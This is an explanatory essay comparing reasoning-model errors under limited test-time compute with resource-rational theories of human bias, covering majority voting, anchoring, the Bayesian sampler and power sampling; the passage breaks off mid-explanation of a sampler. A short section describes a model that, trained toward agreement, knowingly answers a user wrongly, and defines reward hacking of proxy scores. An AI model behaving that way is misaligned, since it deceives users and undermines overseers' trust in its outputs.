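# How Limited Inference-Time Computation Shapes the Errors of Reasoning Models

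## Reasoning models, computation budgets and the sources of error

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training raises the probability of the kinds of text that led to rewarded answers. The model generates the trace piece by piece, and each piece uses some of a limited supply of computation. Computation that a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute or inference compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes it as a growing driver of AI progress.

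Some errors of reasoning models may arise because the model has limited computation, in which case longer reasoning should remove them. Psychologists who hold a view known as resource rationality make a similar argument about people, that many human biases are what a sound reasoner produces when time and effort for thinking are limited. Other model errors come from a missing fact or from training toward the wrong objective. The difference matters for safety because developers can easily add computation as a safeguard, by letting a model reason longer before it acts or by comparing several attempts. This helps if the model stopped too early, but if the model is optimising the wrong objective, it may only make the model better at doing so.

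### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. To generate an answer, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A complete text drawn this way is called a sample. Because each token is drawn at random, asking the same question twice can produce different traces and different answers.

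The overall chance of an answer is a sum over every trace that could precede it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible traces. Running the model many times and counting the answers gives an estimate. This is a simple case of approximate inference, the name for any procedure that estimates a probability distribution that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If the true share of "no" answers is 60%, the estimated share is typically off by about 16 percentage points with 9 samples and about 5 with 101.

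A posterior distribution is the set of probabilities that a reasoner should assign to the possible answers given the evidence. Suppose a reasoner has to decide whether 8,633 is prime. Roughly one number in nine of that size is prime, so before doing any work the reasoner should start at about 11%. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 without finding a factor raises the probability to about 48%, and finding no factor below 50 raises it to about 80%. A sound reasoner who has to stop there should answer that the number is probably prime. That answer is wrong, because 8,633 is 89 times 97, which a little more division would have shown.

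The distribution of a model's answers may not match the posterior that an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge would reach. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the model's distribution but does not bring that distribution closer to the ideal posterior.

### Longer traces and more attempts

There are two basic ways to use more computation at answer time. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes sequential scaling, where later computations build on earlier ones, as in a long trace, from parallel scaling, where they run independently, as in a majority vote. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, count both total and sequential tokens. Ten traces of 1,000 tokens have the same total as one trace of 10,000. But the ten can run in parallel, so their sequential count is only 1,000, and none is long enough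 for an argument that takes 5,000 tokens to write down.

Making several attempts in parallel also requires a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is to return the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. Alternatives are to run candidate programs on tests or to have a model judge the candidates.

The reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a user requests, often differs from the realised reasoning, the amount the model uses. *Extended thinking*, in Amazon's AWS cloud documentation, describes the token budget for Anthropic's Claude models as a target and warns that actual use varies with the task. Several newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, reject token budgets, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. The user sets an effort level instead and, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, the model determines whether to reason and for how long. Researchers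 who control the generation process can intervene more directly through budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* also describes. They insert the marker that ends the reasoning to cap a trace, or suppress that marker to extend one, sometimes also appending the word "Wait".

Agarwal and colleagues found that models write longer traces on harder problems, so comparing long and short traces without controlling for difficulty is partly a comparison of hard and easy problems.

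A larger computation budget does not reliably improve accuracy either. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost reasoning models up to four times the budget of a single answer. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 76.7% of 60 competition mathematics problems in one attempt, and 86.7% when it chose among three of its own attempts. On 160 tasks that required operating apps, reviewing its work every two steps cut the same model's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%. Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. In programming, choosing among three candidates lowered the five models' average by 8.6 percentage points, but keeping the first available candidate whenever the judging stage returned nothing usable turned this loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

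### A yes-or-no question put to a vote

Suppose that a model answers the question about 8,633 correctly in 60% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the majority decides. A vote of three is right if all three attempts are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8% in all. The same calculation for larger votes, and for a model that is right in only 40% of attempts, gives these figures:

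| Attempts in the vote | Vote is right if each attempt is right with probability 0.6 | Vote is right if each attempt is right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as independent attempts accumulate, the accuracy of the majority answer tends to 1 if each attempt is right more than half the time, and to 0 if each is right less than half the time. If each is right exactly half the time, the votes carry no information. This is a quantitative form of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, if both answers are equally likely beforehand and every attempt is right with the same probability above one half, the majority answer is also the most probable one given the votes. An observer who assumes this probability is 0.6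 when it is actually 0.4 will grow more confident in the wrong answer as votes accumulate.

When a problem has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. They tested the effect on 500 mathematics problems that a small model had attempted 256 times each. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. In the vote's other successes, the correct answer won because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

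When a vote fails, the attempts repeat a mistake because it is the most probable answer in the distribution they all come from, not because they influence one another. Repeated draws from a fixed model on a fixed question are independent, and Bay and Yearick found almost no additional dependence when they compared separate sessions.

Average accuracy over a benchmark can hide these changes. If a single attempt has a 0.6 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half, average accuracy is 50% at every vote size, even though accuracy on each question changes. Bahuguna (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, which tested two small models without reasoning training on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single attempt, a vote of 64 lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the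 other, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3% respectively. The average can also rise and then fall as attempts are added, if easy questions improve and hard ones deteriorate at different rates. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported this pattern for earlier systems.

Voting does not change the success rate of a single attempt, but reasoning within the attempt can. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing their weights, the numbers fixed in training. Across ten comparisons, the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right was 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on for the questions that the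 models still got wrong, which made those errors harder to outvote.

Parallel attempts can require a lot of computation even with a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs a thousand tries on average to produce one solution. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore argues for using more computation on individual answers, because once the easy problems are solved, each further problem solved by parallel search often takes exponentially more computation.

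### Three sources of error

A model that wrongly answers "yes, 8,633 is prime" may have run out of computation. Its trace may have stopped testing divisors at 50, or the model may be right in 60% of attempts and the user sampled only one. An error is budget-limited if it shrinks towards zero as computation grows while knowledge and objective stay fixed. The kind of computation matters, because 101 traces that all stop at 50 will agree that 8,633 is prime, whereas one trace that continues to 89 will find a factor. Voting won't help a model in the 0.4 column of the table, but longer reasoning may.

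The trouble may also lie in what the model knows. It may trust a false shortcut for recognising primes, and applying the shortcut ten times more carefully yields the same wrong answer. For facts that nobody can work out, such as an obscure person's birthday, the limit is strict. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove that no procedure which merely queries a fixed model, in sequence or in parallel, can end up with more information about the correct answer than the model already contains. If there are m equally likely answers and the model holds I units of information about the right one, then

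error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday about which the model holds no information, m is 365 and the bound comes to 88%, whatever the budget. (The bound is loose; pure guessing fails 99.7% of the time.)

Zhao and colleagues distinguished such information-limited cases from compute-limited ones, in which the model has the information but doesn't fully use it. They gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without it, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and the model gave more wrong answers because it abstained less often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation, since a longer run with search also brings in new evidence, but it does show that more reasoning achieves little when the model lacks the information it needs.

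Finally, the model may be optimising something other than what its designers intended. If training rewarded agreement with the user, and the user believes that 8,633 is prime, the model may find the factor 89 and still answer that the number is prime. Designers can rarely measure the intended objective directly, so they use a proxy score for training and selection, such as the output of a reward model (a second model that grades answers) or the result of a test suite. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that do not serve the intended objective, and a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to find them.

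False beliefs and wrong objectives both produce errors that persist however much computation a model uses, so persistence alone does not prove that the objective is wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) allows for this distinction by splitting a model's consistent error into the average deviation of its behaviour from the training objective and the deviation of the training objective from the intended one. The paper still links consistent error to misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the designers did not intend. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error from lack of ability differs from error from lack of propensity. It cites one of the study's own experiments, in which small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure. The smallest models made large consistent errors, but nobody would suppose that they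 had a different goal. The objection seems right, and it applies to any attempt to infer a goal from repeated mistakes.

### "Bias" and "incoherence"

"Bias" has two meanings in this field. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of judgment, such as anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to an earlier number. Statistical bias is the part of the error that repeats across attempts at the same question, while variance is the part that differs between attempts. A cognitive bias can produce either kind of error. If the prompt contains the anchor, every attempt shifts the same way and the effect counts as statistical bias. If each attempt starts from its own random guess and stays too close to it, the effect can appear largely as variance.

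Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that is variance. This is unrelated to probabilistic coherence, which means that a set of probability judgments obeys the rules of probability. A model that gives a 70% probability to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain violates those rules, but its error-incoherence is zero if it gives the same two answers on every attempt.

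Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer, and expected future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The critique replied that a highly capable model with tiny errors, almost all due to variance, would score as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same output would score as perfectly coherent. A response on behalf of Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In this narrower sense, a high incoherence score means that a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but doesn't measure how many it makes or how much harm they do.

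## How limited sampling can produce human biases

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's judgments departed systematically from logic and probability theory. They attributed the errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that are quick but fallible. On the resource-rational view, some of these shortcuts are the best methods available to a mind for which thinking takes time and effort, so the biases they produce should shrink when thinking takes less of either.

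### From Simon to the cost of thinking

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, trace the main alternative to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five.

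Simon's idea, known as bounded rationality, developed in two directions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others looked for simple rules that work well in natural environments, while Tversky and Kahneman catalogued biases. Lieder and Griffiths complain that the second group often appealed to limited capacity without specifying the limits, so that almost any error could count as an example. Artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and 1990s produced a more exact definition. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better.

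Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to people. Among all the methods that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

The main drawback of spending more time and attention on one decision is that less is left for the next. Suppose a correct answer to a question is worth $10. A careful method is right 90% of the time but uses $2 worth of time, while a quick method is right 75% of the time and uses 25 cents' worth. The quick method is better, with an average net value of $7.25 against $7.00. If a correct answer is worth $100, the careful method is better, with $88 against $74.75.

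Working out this maximum in one's head would itself take a lot of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people don't have to, because evolution and learning have mostly found the good methods in advance, as far as past experience allows. Lieder (2020) argues that this account fits anchoring and the availability bias, two of Tversky and Kahneman's three classic biases. The availability bias makes things that come to mind easily seem more common than they are.

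### Deciding on a single sample

People often behave as if they had considered only one possibility. When one of two options pays off 70% of the time, the best policy is to choose it every time, but many people choose it only about 70% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. A person would do this if they imagined one outcome on each occasion, drawn with the right probabilities, and acted on it.

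Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, examined how much accuracy people lose by deciding from only a few samples. They imagined a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport. The driver's experience supports a posterior distribution over today's traffic, but the driver can only draw samples from it. Each sample is an imagined state of the roads, and the driver picks the route that is faster in most of them. Suppose that, under the posterior, one route has probability p > 1/2 of being faster. With one sample, the driver picks that route with probability p, and so takes the faster route with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7 this is 58%, compared with 70% for a driver who knows the whole distribution.

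If all values of p are equally likely, a driver with unlimited samples would be right 75% of the time on average. A guess is right 50% of the time and one sample brings this to 66.7%, so the first sample supplies two thirds of the possible improvement. Now suppose that acting on a decision takes five seconds, each sample takes one second, and the decision-maker wins $1 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. These assumptions give the following results:

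| Samples per decision | Decisions that are right | Decisions per hour | Net winnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 720 | $0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 600 | $200 |
| 3 | 70% | 450 | $180 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 360 | $154 |

Taking one sample earns the most, even though taking three or five would improve each decision. Vul and colleagues found that, with these payoffs, a single sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. The best number rises as sampling gets faster, but it stays small over a wide range of sampling times for choices among up to 32 options.

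Some of the evidence that people rely on a few samples comes from comparing individuals with averages. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The proportion who put each new object in a category matched an ideal reasoner's probabilities almost perfectly. But each person's answers looked as if that person had adopted one or a few rules and applied them throughout. Other psychologists had objected that a mind using two samples is too far from the ideal to count as an approximation of it. Vul and colleagues reply that a poor estimate of a probability can still be good enough to choose an action.

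They also predicted that people would draw more samples when more was at stake. Across 25 published experiments on probability matching, the correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because they inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the better option. The data could look the same if higher stakes simply made people pay more attention.

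### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Anchoring is a different problem because its errors have a consistent direction. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number, judged whether the United Nations had more or fewer African countries than that, and then estimated how many it had. Their estimates stayed close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust too little.

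Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) noticed that Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method of approximate inference, can produce a bias like human anchoring, in which estimates stay too close to an initial value. Each sample is a modification of the previous one, and the procedure favours moves towards more probable values. After many steps, the chain visits values in proportion to their posterior probability, wherever it started. If it stops early, its samples are biased towards the starting value. They found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long before this bias disappears, so a mind with limited time may do best to stop while some bias remains.

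A simplified version of the calculation shows how the penalties for errors and for adjustment steps determine the size of the bias. Suppose that the anchor is 20 units from the right answer, and that each step removes on average a fifth of the remaining distance. The first step gains 4 units, the second 3.2, and later steps gain less. If each unit of error carries a penalty of one point and each step a penalty of two, four steps are worth taking, and the estimate ends up 8.2 units short. If the penalty per step falls to one point, seven steps are worth taking and the shortfall is 4.2 units. Doubling the penalty for error instead has the same effect. A person with unlimited time and no penalty for using it would keep adjusting until the bias disappeared.

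In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this by paying people to predict when a bus would leave. Participants first saw ten past departures, so that everyone had the same information. They then made predictions under four conditions, losing either 0 or 30 points for each second they took and either 0 or 10 points for each unit of error. There was no deadline. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, participants came up with their own starting guesses. In the second, with 43, the experimenters supplied an anchor by first asking whether the departure would be before or after a given time. The table shows how far the average estimate moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

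| Prices | Own starting guess | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when errors were penalized but time was not, and least when time was penalized but errors were not. The result for supplied anchors matters because some earlier researchers had concluded that incentives do little to reduce the influence of these anchors.

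The differences between the rows are better evidence than the percentages themselves. Actual departure times were partly random, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would have been closer to the average than the actual times were, and would have scored below 100%. Some of the remaining gap may also be unrelated to effort. Lieder and colleagues mention that people may take a supplied anchor as a hint about the answer, which more thinking would not necessarily correct. Because the experiments tested only two levels of each price, they can't show whether people gradually made more adjustments or switched between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

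### The Bayesian sampler

On average, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, a well-known distortion called conservatism. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain this in *The Bayesian Sampler* as a sensible correction for having few samples.

Their example is the coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts balanced on sticks. To judge the chance of success, a player recalls or imagines some throws and counts the hits. The obvious estimate is the share of hits, but after one imagined success this would be 100%. A better reasoner would combine the count with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible values of the true probability p before any samples. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetric prior proportional to

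p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

where β controls the shape. When β is 1, every value of p is equally likely beforehand. The chance of a particular sequence with S hits in N samples is p^S × (1 − p)^(N−S). Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to

p^(S+β−1) × (1 − p)^(N−S+β−1)

This is a beta distribution, and its mean is the judgment that the player reports:

judgment = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the count. With β = 1, one success in one sample leads to a judgment of two thirds. Since S averages N × p over many sets of samples, the average judgment is

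(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

which lies between p and one half, and approaches p as N grows.

The correction makes judgments more accurate overall. With five samples and β = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from about 18 percentage points to 15 if all values of p are equally likely. But the correction makes judgments of rare events less accurate. When the true probability is 0.05, the typical error rises from about 10 points to 15.

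### How a conjunction can seem more likely than its parts

The same formula can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. A conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts, since every day that is icy and windy is also icy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because they have to check two conditions in each sample.

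Suppose that β is 1, the probability of an icy day is 0.05, and the probability of an icy and windy day is 0.04. A person who judges the first from five samples and the second from two will on average give these answers:

icy: (5 × 0.05 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1.25 / 7 ≈ 0.18

icy and windy: (2 × 0.04 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 1.08 / 4 = 0.27

Usually neither set of samples contains a hit. But five misses are stronger evidence that something is rare than two misses are, so the person answers 1/7 for the single event and 1/4 for the conjunction. If both judgments used five samples, the averages would be 0.18 for the single event and 0.17 for the conjunction, which is the right order. The reversal also occurs when β is 0.27, the value Zhu and colleagues estimated from the probability phrases in a large collection of British English. With that prior, the average is 0.09 for the single event with five samples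 and 0.14 for the conjunction with two.

In a test of the model, 59 students estimated the probabilities of various kinds of weather in England, including conjunctions and conditional probabilities such as the chance of ice given frost. Their answers were inconsistent in the way you would expect if estimates were pulled towards one half. For example, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the probability of A, but people's estimates of the two generally add up to more than that. The model's averages were the best match for 40 of the 59 students, and for 52 of another 84 people who were asked about less closely related kinds of weather.

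Sampling does not easily explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose which of two statements is more likely than when they estimate the probabilities separately. Choosing directly should make it easy to use the same samples for both statements, which would remove the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest two assumptions that are not in the original model. People may remember only a summary of their samples and so have to draw new ones, and being asked for a precise number may lead them to draw more.

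### Response times and confidence

The basic Bayesian sampler treats samples as independent, but successive thoughts tend to be related. People who list animals, for instance, tend to name similar ones in succession. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the independent samples with a chain in which each hypothesis depends on the previous one. Such a chain carries less information than the same number of independent samples. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.8 that decays geometrically with distance, 90 of them carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

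The newer model also accounts for how long people take and how sure they feel. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots contains more than 25. Each sample is a possible number of dots, the person chooses the answer that more samples support, and the response time depends on how many samples they drew. Confidence is the share of samples that agree with the choice, so a person whose samples split seven to three would be 70% confident. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues aim to reproduce the general patterns in all these measures with one process, rather than fit any single task closely.

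In this account, most of the variation in a person's answers comes from the sampling itself, and independent evidence supports this. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people faced the same choice twice. People reversed their preference about a quarter of the time when two gambles had similar expected values, but only about 2% to 5% of the time when one was plainly better, so accidental button presses cannot explain most of the reversals. In a task that required combining several clues, researchers attributed about two thirds of the noise in people's behaviour to randomness in the inference.

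### Plain noise as a rival explanation

Random computation need not mean a small sample corrected by a prior. The researchers Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already proposed a simpler account, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater compare with their own. In this account people count remembered events and report the plain share, but they misread each memory with probability d. An icy day sometimes counts as a day without ice, and the reverse. The average judgment is then

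(1 − 2d) × p + d

which is also pulled towards one half. It equals the Bayesian sampler's average exactly when d = β / (N + 2β). A misreading rate of 1/7 for single events and 1/4 for conjunctions gives the same averages of 0.18 and 0.27 as in the weather example. Average judgments of this kind therefore can't show which account is right.

The two accounts make different predictions about conditional probabilities. The chance of ice on frosty days times the chance of frost, plus the chance of ice on other days times the chance of no frost, should equal the overall chance of ice. In Costello and Watts's account, the errors cancel and the equality holds on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts a total that is too high for closely related rare events, such as ice and frost, and too low for closely related common ones. Zhu and colleagues tested eight such equalities with their 59 students, and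 seven failed in the direction their model predicted.

Other parts of the data are less favourable to Zhu and colleagues' model. When they fitted every individual answer instead of each person's averages, their model did better than the noise model only if they assumed that people draw at most about 17 samples. With more samples allowed, the two models did equally well in the first group, and the noise model did better in the second. They also point out that a modified noise model, in which people sample directly from frosty days to judge the chance of ice, would match all their model's averages. The experiments therefore count against one version of the noise account but do not rule out noise as an explanation.

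The Bayesian sampler applies the same prior to single events and to conjunctions, which is inconsistent because beliefs about the parts of an event constrain beliefs about the whole. Zhu and colleagues describe a consistent prior that is nearly as easy to use and that would produce no conjunction fallacy on average if every judgment used the same number of samples. They suggest that people avoid it because it is often unclear in real life whether an event is simple or compound. Even if they are right, the model is a reasonable use of a few samples but not the best possible one.

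### Whether the theory can be wrong

A mind might face constraints other than limited sampling. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) model a reasoner who watches a series of coin flips and balances the accuracy of its beliefs against a penalty. If precise beliefs are penalized, the reasoner gradually forgets old flips and overestimates small probabilities. At one setting of the penalty, even an endless run of heads raises the estimated chance of heads only to about two thirds. If believing that the world is unpredictable is penalized, the reasoner exaggerates any imbalance in the coin and underestimates small probabilities. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues don't claim that either penalty describes people better than other models do.

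One cost produces overestimates and the other underestimates, so a theorist who can choose the cost after seeing the data can explain either result. This is the most serious objection to resource rationality, and it seems at first to apply to the procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend. They start with a problem and a set of mental operations with costs, derive the best method, compare it with behaviour, and revise the assumptions if the two differ.

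Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality is "a methodological device" for turning assumptions about limits into exact models, not a complete theory of the mind. They also allow the revisions to end in failure if researchers have modelled the constraints as well as the evidence permits and people still behave differently. This answers the objection only if something other than the behaviour being explained determines the constraints. The bus experiments meet that condition fairly well, because the experimenters set the penalties for time and error and the theory predicted how adjustment would change. Lieder and Griffiths also report that people gather too much information before deciding, and so fall short of the standard, in simple perceptual tasks where the best trade-off between speed and accuracy can be calculated.

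### What more computation should change

Experimenters can't set how many samples a person draws, but they can make drawing more of them more or less worthwhile. Response times are an imperfect guide to the number of samples, because people may take longer over a question for the same reason that they get it wrong. Researchers can set the number of samples from a language model, and some have tested its probability judgments against the Bayesian sampler. The theories make different predictions about what increasing the number of samples will do.

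If the Bayesian sampler is right, the average error in a probability judgment is β(1 − 2p) / (N + 2β). For the icy day, with β = 1, it falls from 13 percentage points with 5 samples to 7.5 with 10 and under 2 with 50. The conjunction fallacy needs more samples to disappear. With ten times as many samples for both judgments, 50 for the single event and 20 for the conjunction, the average estimates are 0.067 and 0.082, so the fallacy is smaller but still present. With 500 and 200 samples, they are 0.052 and 0.045, so the conjunction is correctly judged less likely. If only the single event gets extra samples, the fallacy gets worse, because the average estimate for the single event falls to 0.067 while the conjunction's stays at 0.27.

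In Costello and Watts's account, more samples make a person's answers more consistent but leave the averages at 0.18 and 0.27, because the rate of misreading stays the same. Averaging many judgments would not remove the bias under either account. Distinguishing the accounts requires increasing the number of samples behind each judgment and checking whether the average changes.

Extra computation reduces anchoring bias only if it lengthens the chain. In the earlier example, a hundred separate chains that start at the anchor and stop after four steps would still fall 8.2 units short on average, and running more of them would not shrink that gap. A single chain of 400 steps, the same total number of steps, would remove nearly all of the bias.

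Extra sampling should have less effect on errors that come from what people remember or believe. Tversky and Kahneman found that people wrongly think more English words begin with "k" than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Recalling more words in the same way would repeat the mistake. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) distinguishes biases caused by approximations that save computation from biases that arise when a person reasons correctly from false assumptions. Someone who wrongly believes that a bakery keeps changing its chef will change their opinion of the bakery too much after each new pastry, even if they reason more carefully from that belief.

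## Language-model reasoning as approximate inference

Researchers can read and alter the texts that a language model samples. This lets them compare ordinary sampling with procedures whose samples approach a chosen distribution, and check which errors each procedure removes.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, describe a toy model that is small enough to calculate by hand. Asked for 2 + 2, it starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. After planning, it does the calculation and answers 4 with probability 0.95. After guessing, it answers 4 with probability 0.55. Its only other answer is 5. The probability of the right answer is a sum over the two traces that lead to it:

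P(4) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.38 + 0.33 = 0.71

One run draws one trace, so it is right 71% of the time. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats the trace as a latent variable, which is a variable that affects the data but does not appear in them. On this view, a majority vote is a Monte Carlo method. It uses random draws to estimate which answer has the largest total probability, because a real model has too many traces to add up all their probabilities.

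The same view suggests a way to train models when the training data contain questions and answers but no reasoning. Phan and colleagues' method keeps one trace for each training question, samples a new one, and replaces the old trace if the new one reaches the correct answer. Training then makes the stored traces more probable. In the toy model, 54% of the traces that reach the correct answer, 4, are plans (0.38 / 0.71), compared with 40% of all traces, so training would favour planning. But the other 46% are lucky guesses, and training would reinforce those too.

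A model that writes one trace resembles the driver in Vul and colleagues' example, since both act on a single random draw. But the driver samples from a posterior supported by experience, whereas the model samples from whatever distribution its training produced. The toy model's 71% describes how it tends to answer, and no evidence about arithmetic justifies a 29% chance that 2 + 2 is 5.

A long trace also differs from the Markov chains in the theory of anchoring. Those chains reach the right distribution because a rule determines whether to accept each move. Ordinary text generation has no such rule, so a model that keeps writing may either correct an early mistake or build on it.

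### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, added an acceptance rule of this kind. They wanted to know how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get from a base model, meaning a model before that training, simply by sampling from it differently. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, making traces that were already probable more so. Karan and Du sharpened it directly by sampling each trace with probability proportional to

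p(trace)^α

where p is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. They call this the power distribution. With α = 4, a trace that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

A more familiar method, low-temperature sampling, raises the probability of each next token to a power and rescales before drawing it. The two sound equivalent, but they give different results in Ji and colleagues' toy model, here with α = 4 for both:

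| Trace | Original model | Each token sharpened | Whole traces sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then answer 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then answer 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Right answer in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Sharpening token by token raises the first-step probabilities of planning (0.4) and guessing (0.6) to the fourth power, so the model guesses 84% of the time, regardless of what follows. Sharpening whole traces raises the probability of each complete trace to the fourth power instead. Guessing is split between two traces with probabilities 0.33 and 0.27, while nearly all the probability of planning is in one trace of 0.38. After sharpening, that trace outweighs the two guessing traces combined (0.021 against 0.017).

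Ji and colleagues prove that sampling from the power distribution is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with a correction factor for each token. The factor is the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all possible continuations after that token. With α = 4, it is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 for planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 for guessing.

This factor is large when the model is confident about what comes next, whether or not it is right. If the toy model had learned a wrong method of addition and gave the answer 5 in 95% of its plans, sharpening whole traces would lower its accuracy from 35% to 31%. Power sampling can remove errors only where probable traces tend to be correct.

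### How the sampler works

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require adding up p^α over every possible trace. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that needs only the ratio between two traces. Their sampler builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, using low-temperature sampling.
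2. Pick a position in the text so far at random, keep everything before it, and generate the rest again.
3. Compare the new version with the old one and accept it with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The probability of accepting the new version is the smaller of 1 and

[p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]

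where q(new | old) is the chance of generating the new version from the old one. The q terms prevent the sampler from favouring texts merely because low-temperature sampling proposes them often.

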